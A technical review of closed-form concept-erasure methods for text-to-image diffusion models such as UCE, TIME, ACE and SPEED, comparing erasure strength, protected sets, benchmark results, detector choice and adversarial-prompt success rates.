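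In a test that erased five of ten object classes at once, a classifier included the correct object in its top five guesses for 95.6% of AGE's images of the other five classes, compared with 97.6% before any edit and 49.5% with UCE. UCE erased more thoroughly. The classifier's top five guesses never included an erased object with UCE, but did for 4.3% of images with AGE. AGE also fine-tunes the model for 1,000 steps, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of a better replacement.

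*AutoAnchor* (Wen, Zeng and Ding, 2026) has a language model write sentences that contain the target, masks the target, and has the model fill the gap with likely substitutes. It then groups the substitutes by their embeddings, discards any in the target's own group as probable synonyms, and averages the rest. It adjusts this average until the replacement's attention maps in the original image generator resemble the target's. The idea is that a replacement that occupies the same parts of the picture will disturb the generator less.

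Adding these replacements to seven fine-tuning methods lowered the CLIP score between images and the erased concept by about 6% on average for Mickey Mouse and for Van Gogh's style, and by 3.6% for nudity. The final adjustment produced most of the reduction. In the Van Gogh test, the plain average of substitutes hardly changed erasure strength overall and made three of the seven methods clearly worse. A sensible-looking replacement from a person or a language model may therefore work poorly in the image generator.

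Wen and colleagues' method produces an embedding that the UCE formula could take as $c^*$, though they did not test it with closed-form edits. The search added between 37 and 72 seconds on average, which is short compared with 15 minutes of fine-tuning but much longer than a one-second edit.

It also helps to check whether the original model can draw the replacement. Orgad and colleagues found that the success of an edit correlated at 0.73 with how reliably the unedited model produced the replacement when asked for it directly.

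### How strongly to edit

An edit should change the images produced by related prompts and leave those from other prompts alone. Orgad and colleagues built a test set for TIME that measures both. One entry changes "a dog" to "a green dog". Five related prompts, including "a puppy" and "a bulldog", should then produce green animals, while five neighbouring prompts, including "a cat" and "a wolf", should not. The researchers generated 24 images per prompt and used CLIP to decide which description each image fitted better.

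The results below are three percentages, each averaged over 104 edits. Efficacy is the share of images from the edited prompt that changed as intended. Generality is the same share for related prompts, and specificity is the share of images from neighbouring prompts that kept their original character. For efficacy and generality, the last column gives the unedited model's score when the prompt states the desired attribute outright. For specificity, it gives the unedited model's score with the prompts unchanged.

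| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit | Practical ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.5% | 88.1% | 98.1% |
| Generality | 12.3% | 69.0% | 94.7% |
| Specificity | 90.1% | 68.3% | 90.1% |

The edit missed about three in ten images for related prompts and reduced specificity by 22 percentage points. The usual measures of general quality barely reflected this damage. FID on COCO improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10, and the CLIP score fell only from 31.24 to 30.88. Few COCO captions are close to any one edited phrase, so a good COCO score is weak evidence that the edit spared the target's neighbours.

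Generality and specificity conflict because the edit's effect on a prompt depends on the dot product with $c$, not on whether a person would count the prompt as related. "Wolf" may overlap with "dog" nearly as much as "bulldog" does. Changing $\lambda$ does not separate the two, because in the one-target formula it scales both shifts by the same factor.

Orgad and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on a separate set of eight edits. They also compared edits of the bare phrases with edits that added templates such as "A photo of". Each cell gives generality, then specificity, for edits to both keys and values.

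| $\lambda$ | Bare phrases | With templates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60.2% / 67.8% | 67.8% / 65.4% |
| 10 | 61.0% / 67.3% | 65.9% / 65.1% |
| 1,000 | 46.6% / 67.5% | 57.0% / 68.0% |
| 100,000 | 21.6% / 81.6% | 33.1% / 74.5% |

Varying $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10 makes hardly any difference, as the formula predicts when $\lambda$ is small compared with $\lVert c\rVert^2$. With templates, raising it to 1,000 is not worthwhile, because generality falls by 11 points and specificity rises by less than 3.

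A large $\lambda$ is useful when a change should be only partial. Orgad and colleagues also used TIME to balance the proportions of men and women in pictures of 35 professions, searching for a suitable $\lambda$ for each. It was 5,500 or more for 31 of the professions, and a million for "clerk". An erasure should be as complete as possible, so the weights of 0.1 to 1 that researchers use with UCE are a reasonable choice.

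At $\lambda=0.1$, templates raise generality by 7.6 points and lower specificity by 2.4. Reducing $\lambda$ from 10 to 0.1 had no such effect, so the gain probably comes from using the phrase in several contexts. But the case for templates is not strong. Bare phrases with $\lambda=0.01$ reached 64.6% and 68.0%, a harmonic mean of 66.3%, compared with 66.6% for the best setting with templates, and eight edits are too few to tell which is better.

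The evidence for editing keys as well as values is more consistent. At $\lambda=0.1$ with templates, editing both raised generality by 8 points and lowered specificity by 4, compared with editing values alone. Editing both also gave higher generality at every other $\lambda$ up to 1,000, with or without templates. For erasure, the gain in generality usually justifies the loss of specificity, because a missed prompt produces the concept the developer wanted to remove.

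### What to protect, and how many phrases to erase

A protected set can reduce the shift for some embeddings much more than for others, which $\lambda$ cannot do. The invented three-dimensional example from the previous section had target $c=(1,0,0)$, replacement $c^*=(0,1,0)$ and $\lambda=0.1$. We now add a phrase we want to keep, $p=(0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$, which partly overlaps with the target. TIME moves the target's output 91% of the distance from its original value to the replacement's output, and moves the output for $p$ by 55% of that distance. With $p$ in the protected set at weight 1, UCE moves the target's output by 87% of the distance and the output for $p$ by only 7%.

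It is less clear how much protection a real edit needs. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten object classes one at a time without protecting any phrase. A classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of images on average, down from 78.2%, and its accuracy on the other nine classes did not fall. But *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports that when UCE erased five of the same ten classes together, accuracy on the other five fell from 78.0% to 23.4%.

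The number of objects can't explain the whole difference. When Gandikota and colleagues erased all ten objects together, the CLIP score on COCO fell by only 0.3 points, compared with 5 points when five objects were erased in the other paper's test. The two groups probably ran UCE with different settings, so a poor score for UCE may be partly due to the settings used.

Erasing artists requires a longer list of protected names. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten random artists while varying the number of protected ones, then examined 100 further artists who were neither erased nor protected. The edit left the pictures generated for these 100 nearly unchanged only when at least 500 other artists were protected. Protecting some artists therefore also helps protect those not on the list, presumably because artists' names have similar embeddings.

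An editor can also protect ordinary language. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* presents a related closed-form method that rotates the outputs of $W_k$ and $W_v$. The method protects the average of $cc^\top$ over all the tokens in 30,000 COCO captions, much as MEMIT protects a random sample of ordinary inputs. Computing this average takes three seconds, and it can be reused for any target. In a test that erased 100 celebrities, including the average lowered the FID from 22.76 to 18.33 and the share of erased faces that a detector still recognised from 6.7% to 3.4%.

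Even a long protected set cannot support an unlimited number of edits. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and protected all the rest:

| Artists erased | Artists protected | FID on COCO | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.49 | 31.32 |
| 10 | 990 | 15.56 | 31.48 |
| 100 | 900 | 15.09 | 30.08 |
| 500 | 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 |
| 1,000 | None | 85.48 | 16.79 |

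General quality holds for up to about 100 erasures but has collapsed by 500. Each additional erasure also removes an artist from the protected set, so both numbers change together in the table. Still, protecting 500 artists was enough when only ten were erased, which suggests that the number of edits is the main cause of the collapse.

The limit of 100 applies to picture quality and not to erasure, because COCO captions do not show whether the artists have been erased. In tests on celebrities, *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* found that UCE began failing to erase people long before it ruined the pictures. A face detector still recognised 2.5% of the erased people after 10 erasures, 38.9% after 50 and 58.7% after 100. Similar embeddings are a likely reason here as well. To redirect some names to a replacement and leave others alone, the new matrix must respond to small differences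 between their embeddings, and the ridge term suppresses such responses.

### Editing only the directions that protected phrases do not use

The small shifts that UCE causes in protected phrases add up over many edits. A null-space edit avoids these shifts by allowing only changes that don't affect the protected phrases. *ACE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) and *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) both apply this idea to concept erasure, following earlier work on language models.

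Let the protected embeddings be the columns of a matrix $C_0$. Every embedding is the sum of a part that some combination of these columns can produce and a part perpendicular to all of them. Let $P$ be the matrix that keeps only the perpendicular part, so that $PC_0=0$. If the change to the weights has the form $\Delta P$, then

$$(W_{\text{old}}+\Delta P)\,C_0=W_{\text{old}}C_0$$

and the output for every protected phrase stays exactly the same, whatever $\Delta$ is. To find $P$, the program computes the singular value decomposition of $C_0C_0^\top$, which yields 768 perpendicular directions and a number for each that measures how much the protected phrases use it. The directions with the number zero form the null space. With these as the columns of $\hat U$, the projection is $P=\hat U\hat U^\top$.

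The change acts on the target only through its perpendicular part, $Pc$. The least-squares problem is therefore the same as before with $Pc$ in place of $c$, and for a single target the solution is

$$Wx=W_{\text{old}}x+\frac{Pc\cdot x}{\lVert Pc\rVert^2+\lambda}\;W_{\text{old}}(c^*-c)$$

For a protected $x$, the dot product is zero. In the three-dimensional example, $Pc=(0.64,\,0,\,-0.48)$, so $p$ does not move and the target still moves 86% of the way. But when the target closely resembles something protected, $Pc$ becomes short, which weakens the erasure.

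The gains are largest after many edits. When Wang and colleagues erased 1,000 concepts, the FID on COCO was 47.36 for ACE and 69.17 for UCE, and the two edited models produced nudity at similar rates. They also erased 1,000 objects and tested whether the model could still draw related ones. On average, it succeeded in 53.0% of images with ACE, 3.5% with UCE and 88.2% before the edit. ACE is clearly better than UCE, but Wang and colleagues overstate the result when they call its pictures indistinguishable from the original model's. The original model's FID was 14.37, and the share of horn images that were recognisable fell from 99.2% to 10.8% after the ACE edit.

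Exact protection also leaves fewer dimensions for the edit. The null space has 768 dimensions minus the rank of $C_0$, so each protected phrase whose embedding is not a linear combination of the others removes one. With 768 such phrases, $P$ is zero and no edit is possible. The usual workaround is to include in the null space directions along which the protected embeddings have only small components. This makes room for the edit, but the protected outputs are no longer exactly fixed.

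Li and colleagues instead shorten the list of protected phrases. They first compute an edit that protects nothing, $\Delta_{\text{erase}}$, and measure how far it would move each candidate $c_0$, as $\lVert\Delta_{\text{erase}}c_0\rVert^2$. They then protect only the candidates that would move more than average. This fits the finding that damage is mostly local, since protecting a phrase that the edit would barely move uses up a dimension for little benefit.

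SPEED then adds slightly altered copies of the remaining embeddings, to cover more of the space around each one. It alters them along the directions to which $W_{\text{old}}$ responds least, so the copies keep nearly the same meaning for the image generator. SPEED also keeps the output for the start marker unchanged. Nothing precedes this marker, so its embedding is the same in every prompt, and an edit that changed its output would affect every picture.

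*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* tested SPEED on celebrities. A detector recognised 3.2% of the erased people after SPEED erased 10, and 5.2% after it erased 100. After 100 erasures, the detector recognised celebrities who were not on the erasure list in 92.7% of images, compared with 76.8% for UCE and 97.5% for the original model. SPEED took 5 seconds to erase 100 people, not counting the time to prepare the protected set, and UCE took 2.1 seconds.

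## Testing the edit: named, suggestive, reworded and adversarial prompts

Most of the results so far come from prompts that contain the erased name. These are the easiest prompts for a closed-form edit, because the edit changes the output for exactly that name. A prompt can also call for the concept indirectly, by rewording it, or with wording found by an automated search. UCE does worse on such prompts, by an amount that depends on the concept and on how researchers count failures.

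### Prompts that name the target

In the object test described earlier, Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 images of each of ten objects. After the edit, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of images on average, down from 78.2%. The rate fell to zero for five objects, including the French horn and the cassette player. Before the edit, the classifier had recognised the French horn in 99.6% of images but the cassette player in only 15.6%, so the cassette player's fall to zero is weaker evidence that the edit works.

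The edit was least effective for "garbage truck" and "church", which were still recognisable in 14.8% and 8.4% of images. For "golf ball", recognition fell from 97.4% to 0.8%, even though UCE matches only the last token of a phrase. Erasing all ten objects in a single edit worked almost as well as erasing them separately, leaving the objects recognisable in 4.0% of images.

Fine-tuning did worse on the same objects. After training with the version of ESD that changes the weights outside cross-attention, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 12.6% of images on average, and in 54.2% for "church". ESD often removed the crosses and coloured windows but left the building. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy on the other nine objects from 78.2% to 63.2%, compared with 79.8% for UCE. UCE's inventors ran these tests themselves, but UCE erased objects just as thoroughly in the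 five-object test from *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*.

The edit also works when the whole prompt is the word "nudity". A UCE model with nudity erased then produces unrelated images, as the formula predicts, because the word now has nearly the same keys and values as an empty prompt. A developer who tested the edit only with the phrase it targets would conclude that the concept was gone.

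### Suggestive prompts

Gandikota and colleagues ran all 4,703 I2P prompts through a model with "nudity" erased, and NudeNet classified 49% fewer images as nude than for the unedited model. In 2024 Gong and colleagues reported what looks like a much better result for UCE on the same prompts. They counted 186 exposed body parts, 71% fewer than the 646 for the unedited model.

Part of the difference is that one group counted images and the other counted body parts. Suppose ten images each show three exposed parts, which makes 30 detections. An edit fully clothes the people in five of the images and leaves two exposed parts in each of the others. The number of nude images falls by 50%, but detections fall from 30 to 10, or 67%. An edit that makes many images somewhat less explicit therefore looks better when researchers count parts.

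The groups also seem to have set up the detector differently. For unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, the ESD paper reported 796 images with exposed body parts, which must contain at least 796 parts, but Gong and colleagues found only 646 parts.

Results also depend on which body parts count as nudity. *Beyond Text Prompts* uses a confidence threshold of 0.6 and counts nine labels as nudity, including exposed feet, armpits and bellies. An edit that puts nude figures into swimwear could fail by that list but pass by Schramowski and colleagues' narrower count.

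Even when the same group uses the same detector, the result depends on what else the edit contains. Gandikota and colleagues also made a combined model that removed nudity, erased artists' styles and balanced the gender of professions. It produced 58% fewer nude images, compared with 49% fewer when they removed only nudity. When they erased a list of 20 sensitive terms rather than the single word, UCE removed more nudity than ESD did.

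When only "nudity" was erased, the version of ESD that trains weights outside cross-attention did better than UCE, with a reduction of 64%. The version that trains only the cross-attention weights, the same part of the model that UCE edits with a formula, did about as well as UCE. This suggests that the limit on suggestive prompts comes mainly from the choice of weights to edit, and much less from using a formula instead of training.

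UCE removes male nudity less thoroughly than female nudity, probably because web captions use the word "nudity" mostly for pictures of women, so the target embedding lies closer to prompts that produce those pictures. But *Beyond Text Prompts* reports that NudeNet still detected exposed female breasts and buttocks in images generated from I2P prompts with both UCE and ESD.

I2P is also a rather weak test of nudity. The 796 images from the unedited model are only 17% of the total, so five in six prompts had nothing for an edit to remove. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, cite an even lower figure. NudeNet gave only 2.8% of I2P images a probability of nudity above 50%, which is partly why they built a larger set of prompts.

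### Prompts with varied wording

The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (HUB) covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon and game characters, and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). For each concept, a language model lists 15 attributes, such as setting, clothing and posture, then writes about 10,000 prompts that combine up to three of them. Another 5,000 prompts are translations into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese, and 1,000 are adversarial. A detector checks the images generated from the attribute-based prompts, and the main score, called the target proportion, is the share of those images in which it finds the concept.

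Moon and colleagues used a face recogniser to detect celebrities. To detect characters and styles, they used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. They gave it three pictures that the unedited generator had made from the same prompt and asked whether the new picture showed the same concept. On labelled test images, this detector recognised 83.2% of characters and 82.5% of styles, and wrongly flagged 1.5% and 4.7% of other images, respectively. Because of these false alarms, a target proportion of 0.01 for a character is about as low as the detector can measure.

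Moon and colleagues wanted varied prompts because people can describe a concept through synonyms, which a simple "a photo of" prompt does not test. HUB meets this aim only in part, because its prompts for characters, celebrities and styles vary the scene but keep the name. For characters and celebrities, the language model was instructed to write scenes with the target, and every sample prompt in the paper contains the target's name. For styles, it was instructed to mention the artist's style explicitly.

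HUB's prompts for people, characters and artists name the concept, but its sample prompts for violence describe violent events without the word "violent". The paper prints no samples for nudity, another unsafe category, but the language model wrote those prompts under the same instructions, so many of them probably lack the word "nudity". HUB's nudity test is therefore probably a test of reworded prompts.

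Moon also led *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026), which compares UCE with several other methods on ten of the HUB concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Three of those methods, ESD, MACE and Receler, use fine-tuning. MACE combines a closed-form step with small trained add-ons for each concept, and Receler trains small eraser modules in the cross-attention layers, partly on adversarial prompts.

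| Concept | Measure | Unedited | UCE | ESD | MACE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three styles | Target proportion | 0.655 | 0.372 | 0.103 | 0.189 | 0.033 |
| | Retention | 0.636 | 0.140 | 0.408 | 0.454 | 0.287 |
| Three characters | Target proportion | 0.855 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.006 |
| | Retention | 0.663 | 0.482 | 0.310 | 0.337 | 0.152 |
| Three celebrities | Target proportion | 0.685 | 0.002 | 0.078 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
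| | Retention | 0.621 | 0.474 | 0.467 | 0.341 | 0.399 |
| Nudity | Target proportion | 0.377 | 0.196 | 0.152 | 0.060 | 0.149 |
| | Retention | 0.609 | 0.571 | 0.124 | 0.133 | 0.327 |

Retention is the share of images in which a detector finds a requested concept other than the erased one. For styles, characters and celebrities, these other concepts are the nine remaining ones in the same HUB category. Nudity has no comparable set, so the researchers used the 100 dictionary words closest to the target according to CLIP.

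The 2026 study's target proportions for UCE on the nine named concepts match those in the HUB paper to three decimal places. They are almost certainly the same measurements, so they do not independently confirm the HUB paper's results.

UCE erased characters and celebrities almost completely, even though the prompts placed each name in thousands of different scenes. The target proportion fell from 0.683 to 0.034 over all ten characters in HUB, and from 0.628 to 0.001 over all ten celebrities. With translated prompts, it was 0.014 for characters and 0.001 for celebrities, although names often stay the same in translation. The edits did not generally spoil the rest of the picture. When prompts named an erased celebrity, a vision-language model found 57.6% of the other objects mentioned, slightly more than the 55.5% before the edits. Closed-form edits can therefore work beyond the exact phrase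 they target. An embedding of "Pikachu" apparently stays close enough to the target in almost any sentence for the edit to redirect it.

For nudity, the target proportion fell only from 0.377 to 0.196, a 48% reduction. Gandikota and colleagues found nearly the same reduction on I2P. The two prompt sets have little in common except that they rarely use the erased word, so the agreement makes the result more credible.

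The edit can fall short even when the prompt names the concept. For Van Gogh, the target proportion fell from 0.679 to 0.242, although the instructions required every prompt to mention his style. One possible reason is that the language model built the style prompts from motifs that recur in an artist's work, and some prompts also describe the brushwork, so they can produce something like a Van Gogh even without his name. This can't be the whole explanation, because ESD reached 0.029 on the same prompts. UCE usually replaces an artist with "art", which still calls for a painting and may make it easier for the rest of the prompt to bring the style back.

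*Beyond Text Prompts* tests real changes of wording by erasing "gun" and then using prompts, many of which name a particular kind of firearm instead. A gun still appeared in 8% of cases with UCE and 2% with ESD. The edit evidently also affects words closely related to the target, as one would expect if their embeddings point in similar directions.

The researchers then repeated the erasure on a collection of related phrases. Adding these phrases lowered UCE's failure rate from 8% to 2% but made the edit much less precise. The researchers also measured how well the model still drew cameras, which people hold and use somewhat as they do guns. The share of successful camera pictures was 92.5% before any edit, 87.3% after UCE erased the single word and 39.7% after it erased the collection.

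### What the edit costs

For nudity, UCE reduced retention far less than fine-tuning with ESD did. Retention fell from 0.609 to 0.571 with UCE and to 0.124 with ESD, although ESD left slightly less nudity, with a target proportion of 0.152 compared with 0.196 for UCE. In the HUB paper, Moon and colleagues give the example of the word "machine". The unedited model drew a recognisable machine in eight of ten images. After the removal of unsafe content, the UCE model drew one in all ten images, and the ESD and MACE models drew one in none.

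UCE did more harm to characters, reducing retention from 0.663 to 0.482. The characters closest to the erased one were affected most. After UCE erased Mickey Mouse, the model drew Minnie Mouse in none of its images, down from nine in ten. Matching on the last token may contribute, since both names end in "Mouse", but ESD, MACE and Receler also scored zero.

The result for styles is the most alarming and the hardest to believe. Erasing one artist with UCE reduced retention of the other nine from 0.636 to 0.140 on average. After the Picasso edit, the detector still found Picasso's style in 47.6% of images from Picasso prompts, but found the other artists' styles in only 4.9% of images from theirs. The one-target formula predicts the opposite, that the edit would damage the target more than the other artists, because their embeddings should usually extend less far in the target's direction than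 the target's own embedding does.

Other results do not show such damage. In a smaller test in the HUB paper, after UCE erased Van Gogh, the detector still recognised eight of ten images for "Manet" and nine of ten for "Renoir", compared with ten and nine for the unedited model. Both painters are among the nine whose retention supposedly fell to 0.097 after the Van Gogh edit. The prompts were different, but that hardly explains so large a gap. Gandikota and colleagues also found little damage to other artists when they protected enough names. The value of 0.140 may come from the protected set or software settings, and it needs independent replication before anyone treats it as typical of UCE.

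In the HUB paper, Moon and colleagues ranked seven methods on nine measures. UCE had the best average rank, 2.8, but came sixth in removing the target. It did well on average because of its speed, picture quality and preservation of other content. The average counts these equally with erasure, so it is of limited use to a developer whose main concern is blocking nudity.

### The same edit under two detectors

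The HUB paper also reports a much worse result for UCE on nudity. The target proportion was 0.515 before the edit and 0.514 after, so the edit seemed to do nothing. Moon and colleagues measured this with Q16, a CLIP-based classifier for inappropriate content in general, whereas the 2026 study used NudeNet.

| Method | Nudity by NudeNet | Nudity by Q16 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.377 | 0.515 |
| UCE | 0.196 | 0.514 |
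| ESD | 0.152 | 0.222 |
| MACE | 0.060 | 0.399 |
| Receler | 0.149 | 0.163 |

The FID and retention scores for these methods agree in the two papers, so both probably used the same edited models and differ only in the detector. In the HUB paper, those models had nudity, violence and disturbing content erased together. If the models are the same, the 2026 figure of 0.196 also applies to this broader edit rather than to one aimed at "nudity" alone.

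NudeNet detects particular exposed body parts, while Q16 classifies the image as a whole. UCE may often have covered the body without making the picture less sexual. Q16 does respond to erasure by other methods, since its scores fell by more than half for ESD and by more than two thirds for Receler. The pattern was the same on I2P, where Q16 flagged 33.9% of images from the unedited model, 35.6% from UCE and 18.9% from ESD.

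UCE ranks last of the four methods with both detectors, but MACE ranks first with NudeNet and third with Q16. On these numbers, UCE would be moderately useful to a developer who only needs to prevent explicit nudity, but useless to one who needs to prevent sexual images in general. Both would need to know which detector produced a "nudity" score to learn this from it.

### Adversarial prompts

An adversarial prompt comes from an automated search for wording that makes an edited model produce the erased concept. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. In 2024, Gong and colleagues used three different searches to attack a model from which UCE had erased nudity, and measured rates of 79.6%, 80.3% and 33.1%.

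The 2026 rates are higher still. Moon and colleagues used two searches, UnlearnDiffAtk and MMA-Diffusion, and counted an attempt as successful if NudeNet detected nudity:

| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| ESD | 95.8% | 62.0% |
| Receler | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| MACE | 83.1% | 8.0% |

Fine-tuned methods share this weakness with closed-form edits. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded more than four times in five against every fine-tuned method, including Receler, whose training uses adversarial prompts. UCE was still the most vulnerable of the four methods under both searches, by a large margin under MMA-Diffusion.

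MACE's 8.0% attack rate is less impressive because the same edit raised the FID on COCO from 13.20 to 22.15 and lowered retention from 0.609 to 0.133. A model that has trouble drawing ordinary things will also have trouble drawing a nude person, whatever the prompt, so a low attack rate counts in an edit's favor only if the model still works otherwise.

Adversarial prompts were much less successful against UCE when the target was a character or a celebrity. HUB uses a search method called Ring-A-Bell to produce 1,000 adversarial prompts per concept. On these prompts, the 2026 study found the three characters in 1.1% of UCE's images and the three celebrities in 0.1%, compared with 42.5% and 45.0% for the unedited model. The rates fell less for styles, from 55.5% to 32.7%, and for nudity, from 73.1% to 42.7%. The concepts that UCE erased well on ordinary prompts were therefore also rarely drawn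 from adversarial ones. But Ring-A-Bell is a fairly mild test for characters, since even the unedited model drew them only half as often from its prompts as from ordinary ones.

Which erasure method looks safer can also depend on the search used to find adversarial prompts, so testing with one search is not enough. In the "gun" test of *Beyond Text Prompts*, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 36% of attempts against UCE and 20% against ESD, while another search, P4D, succeeded in 8% against UCE and 47% against ESD.

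The success rate also depends on which prompts the search starts from and how long it may run, so the rise from about 80% in 2024 to 99.2% in 2026 does not mean that UCE became weaker or that attackers improved by 20 points. A search that adapts to each edited model will usually succeed more often than a fixed list of prompts. The edits themselves can differ in the phrases they target and in the weights on the protected set and the ridge term.

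The choice of detector alone can change the conclusion. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity, NudeNet flagged 73.1% of the unedited model's images and 42.7% of UCE's, so by this measure the edit prevented a good part of the nudity. Q16 flagged 62.3% and 62.9%, indicating that the edit prevented none. An attack success rate should therefore be reported with the unedited model's rate, measured with the same prompts and detector.

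Even a carefully measured attack success rate is only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, because it counts the successes that one search found within its limits, and a better search can find more. A low rate may therefore only reflect a poor search, although a high rate is good evidence that the erasure fails against determined users.

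## Why the edit misses prompts that use other words

UCE removes a character almost completely from prompts that keep the name but vary everything else, yet it removes only about half of the nudity from prompts that rarely use the word. Much of this difference arises because the formula computes the edit from the embeddings of a few chosen phrases. The text encoder also contributes by spreading each word's meaning over the rest of the prompt.

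### One linear map before an unchanged network

UCE turns every key and value projection into $W_{\text{old}}T$, with the same matrix $T$ in every layer. For one target phrase, $T$ does the following to an embedding $x$:

$$Tx=x+(r\cdot x)\,(c^*-c),\qquad r=\Big(cc^\top+\mu\sum_P c_jc_j^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}c$$

Without protected phrases, $r$ is $c/(\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda)$, which gives the shift from the earlier sections. The vector $r$ works as a detector for the target. Its dot product with $x$, called the reading, sets how much of the difference between replacement and target the edit adds to $x$. At a reading of 1 the edit adds all of it, and at 0 it leaves $x$ unchanged. At a negative reading it pushes $x$ away from the replacement and towards the target.

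The edited model responds to $x$ as the original would respond to $Tx$ only if the developer edits every cross-attention layer. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes LocoEdit, a closed-form method that changes only the layers and attention heads most responsible for a concept, so the remaining layers still use the original embeddings.

Everything after $T$ is the original network, since about 98% of the diffusion model's parameters keep their old values. The edit therefore fails on any prompt whose transformed embeddings would lead the original network to draw the concept. That network draws nudity from many different prompts, but the developer computed $T$ from one word or a short list.

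In most cases $T$ doesn't discard anything either. It is the product $AB^{-1}$ from the procedure above, and it has an inverse whenever $A$ has one. For one target and no protected phrases, $A$ lacks an inverse only if $c\cdot c^* = -\lambda$. If $T$ is invertible, then for every set of embeddings the original model could receive, there is another set from which the edited model draws the same picture. The edited model can therefore still draw the concept, but from different inputs. Ordinary text may never produce those inputs, because the text encoder can output only certain embeddings, so this argument alone doesn't show that an edit will fail in practice.

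### A paraphrase that overlaps only partly with the target

The invented three-dimensional example shows what $T$ does to a paraphrase. The target is again $c=(1,0,0)$, the replacement $c^*=(0,1,0)$ and $\lambda=0.1$. Suppose that the original model also draws the concept from a differently worded prompt, whose embedding is $g=(0.28,\,0,\,0.96)$. Its dot product with the target is 0.28, so the plain edit gives a reading of $0.28/1.1\approx0.25$, and

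$$Tg=(0.28,\,0,\,0.96)+0.25\,(-1,\,1,\,0)\approx(0.03,\,0.25,\,0.96)$$

The edit has replaced nearly all of the part that the paraphrase shares with the target, but that part was small, and the 0.96 in the last position is unchanged. If the network's rendering of the concept depends mainly on that last number, the picture will be much the same as before.

A paraphrase can strongly evoke the concept even when its embedding has a small dot product with the edit's detector direction. The dot product is linear, but the U-Net is nonlinear and can learn to draw the same thing from embeddings that point in quite different directions. An edit with a single target has only one detector direction in a 768-dimensional space, so it affects a paraphrase only to the extent that the text encoder places the paraphrase along that direction.

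The text encoder often places a reworded prompt close enough to the target for the edit to affect it. TIME's edits carried over to 69% of images for related prompts, and erasing the word "gun" also removed most pictures of particular firearms. In their paper on double projections, Zhang and colleagues say that edits damage protected phrases because those phrases overlap with the target, but the same overlap lets an edit reach a synonym. Reducing it everywhere would protect more neighbouring concepts but also cause the edit to miss more paraphrases.

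Protecting a neighbour can reverse the edit's effect on a paraphrase. With $p=(0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$ in the protected set at weight 1, the detector changes from $(0.91,\,0,\,0)$ to $(0.87,\,0,\,-0.56)$. The negative last number cancels most of the reading for $p$. But it also acts on the paraphrase, which has a larger last number than $p$, and the paraphrase's reading becomes $0.87\times0.28-0.56\times0.96\approx-0.30$. Because this reading is negative, the edit now pushes the paraphrase towards the target.

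| Embedding | Before the edit | Plain edit | UCE with $p$ protected | Null-space edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target $c$ | (1, 0, 0) | (0.09, 0.91, 0) | (0.13, 0.87, 0) | (0.14, 0.86, 0) |
| Neighbour $p$ | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.05, 0.55, 0.8) | (0.53, 0.07, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| Paraphrase $g$ | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | (0.03, 0.25, 0.96) | (0.58, −0.30, 0.96) | (0.66, −0.38, 0.96) |

Protection lowers the redirection of the target only from 91% to 87%, which a developer would hardly notice, but it raises the paraphrase's component along the target from 0.28 to 0.58. The null-space edit, which keeps the neighbour's output exactly unchanged, raises it to 0.66. Both edits would pass a test that used only the target phrase and the protected phrases.

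This toy example uses numbers chosen to make the effect clear. A paraphrase that lies between the target and the neighbour, such as $(0.8,\,0,\,0.6)$, still moves towards the replacement, though its reading falls from 0.73 to 0.36. In 768 dimensions the outcome depends on where the real embeddings lie, and a reversal may be rare. Weaker redirection is probably more common, because protection makes the detector less sensitive to features the protected phrases share, and a paraphrase may also have those features.

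In a 2026 study, Moon and colleagues saw a related weakening of erasure in a real model. They erased Pikachu by removing directions computed from text embeddings, and varied the number of protected prompts from 0 to 180. With no protected prompts, the character almost disappeared, along with much else, but it came back quickly as they protected more prompts. Their edit removes directions, whereas UCE substitutes one phrase for another, so the experiment supports the general tension between protection and erasure but not the reversal in the toy case.

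### The alignment residual

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, attribute incomplete erasure to a different cause, the gap between $Wc$ and its goal, $W_{\text{old}}c^*$, which they call the alignment residual. They point out that earlier closed-form methods almost never reduce this gap to zero, so the model may keep part of the target. They argue that the gap widens with complex prompts, whose embeddings differ from those of the simple phrases used in the edit.

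The size of this residual follows from TIME's formula. With the target embeddings as the columns of $C$, their replacements as the columns of $C^*$ and no protected phrases,

$$WC-W_{\text{old}}C^*=\lambda\,W_{\text{old}}(C-C^*)\,(C^\top C+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

For a single target, the residual is the original gap multiplied by $1-\beta$, the share of the old output that remains after the edit. This share is 9% in the toy example and far less in Stable Diffusion. The residual can be larger when an edit has several nearly parallel targets that need different replacements, because the last factor then magnifies their differences. Protected phrases also increase the residual, as the fall from 91% to 87% showed.

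Even a small remainder of the concept can become visible because, at every step, the generator amplifies the difference between the prompt's effect and the empty prompt's, commonly by a factor of 7.5. If the edit uses the empty prompt as the replacement, a fully redirected prompt leaves almost no difference to amplify, but a partly redirected one still leaves some.

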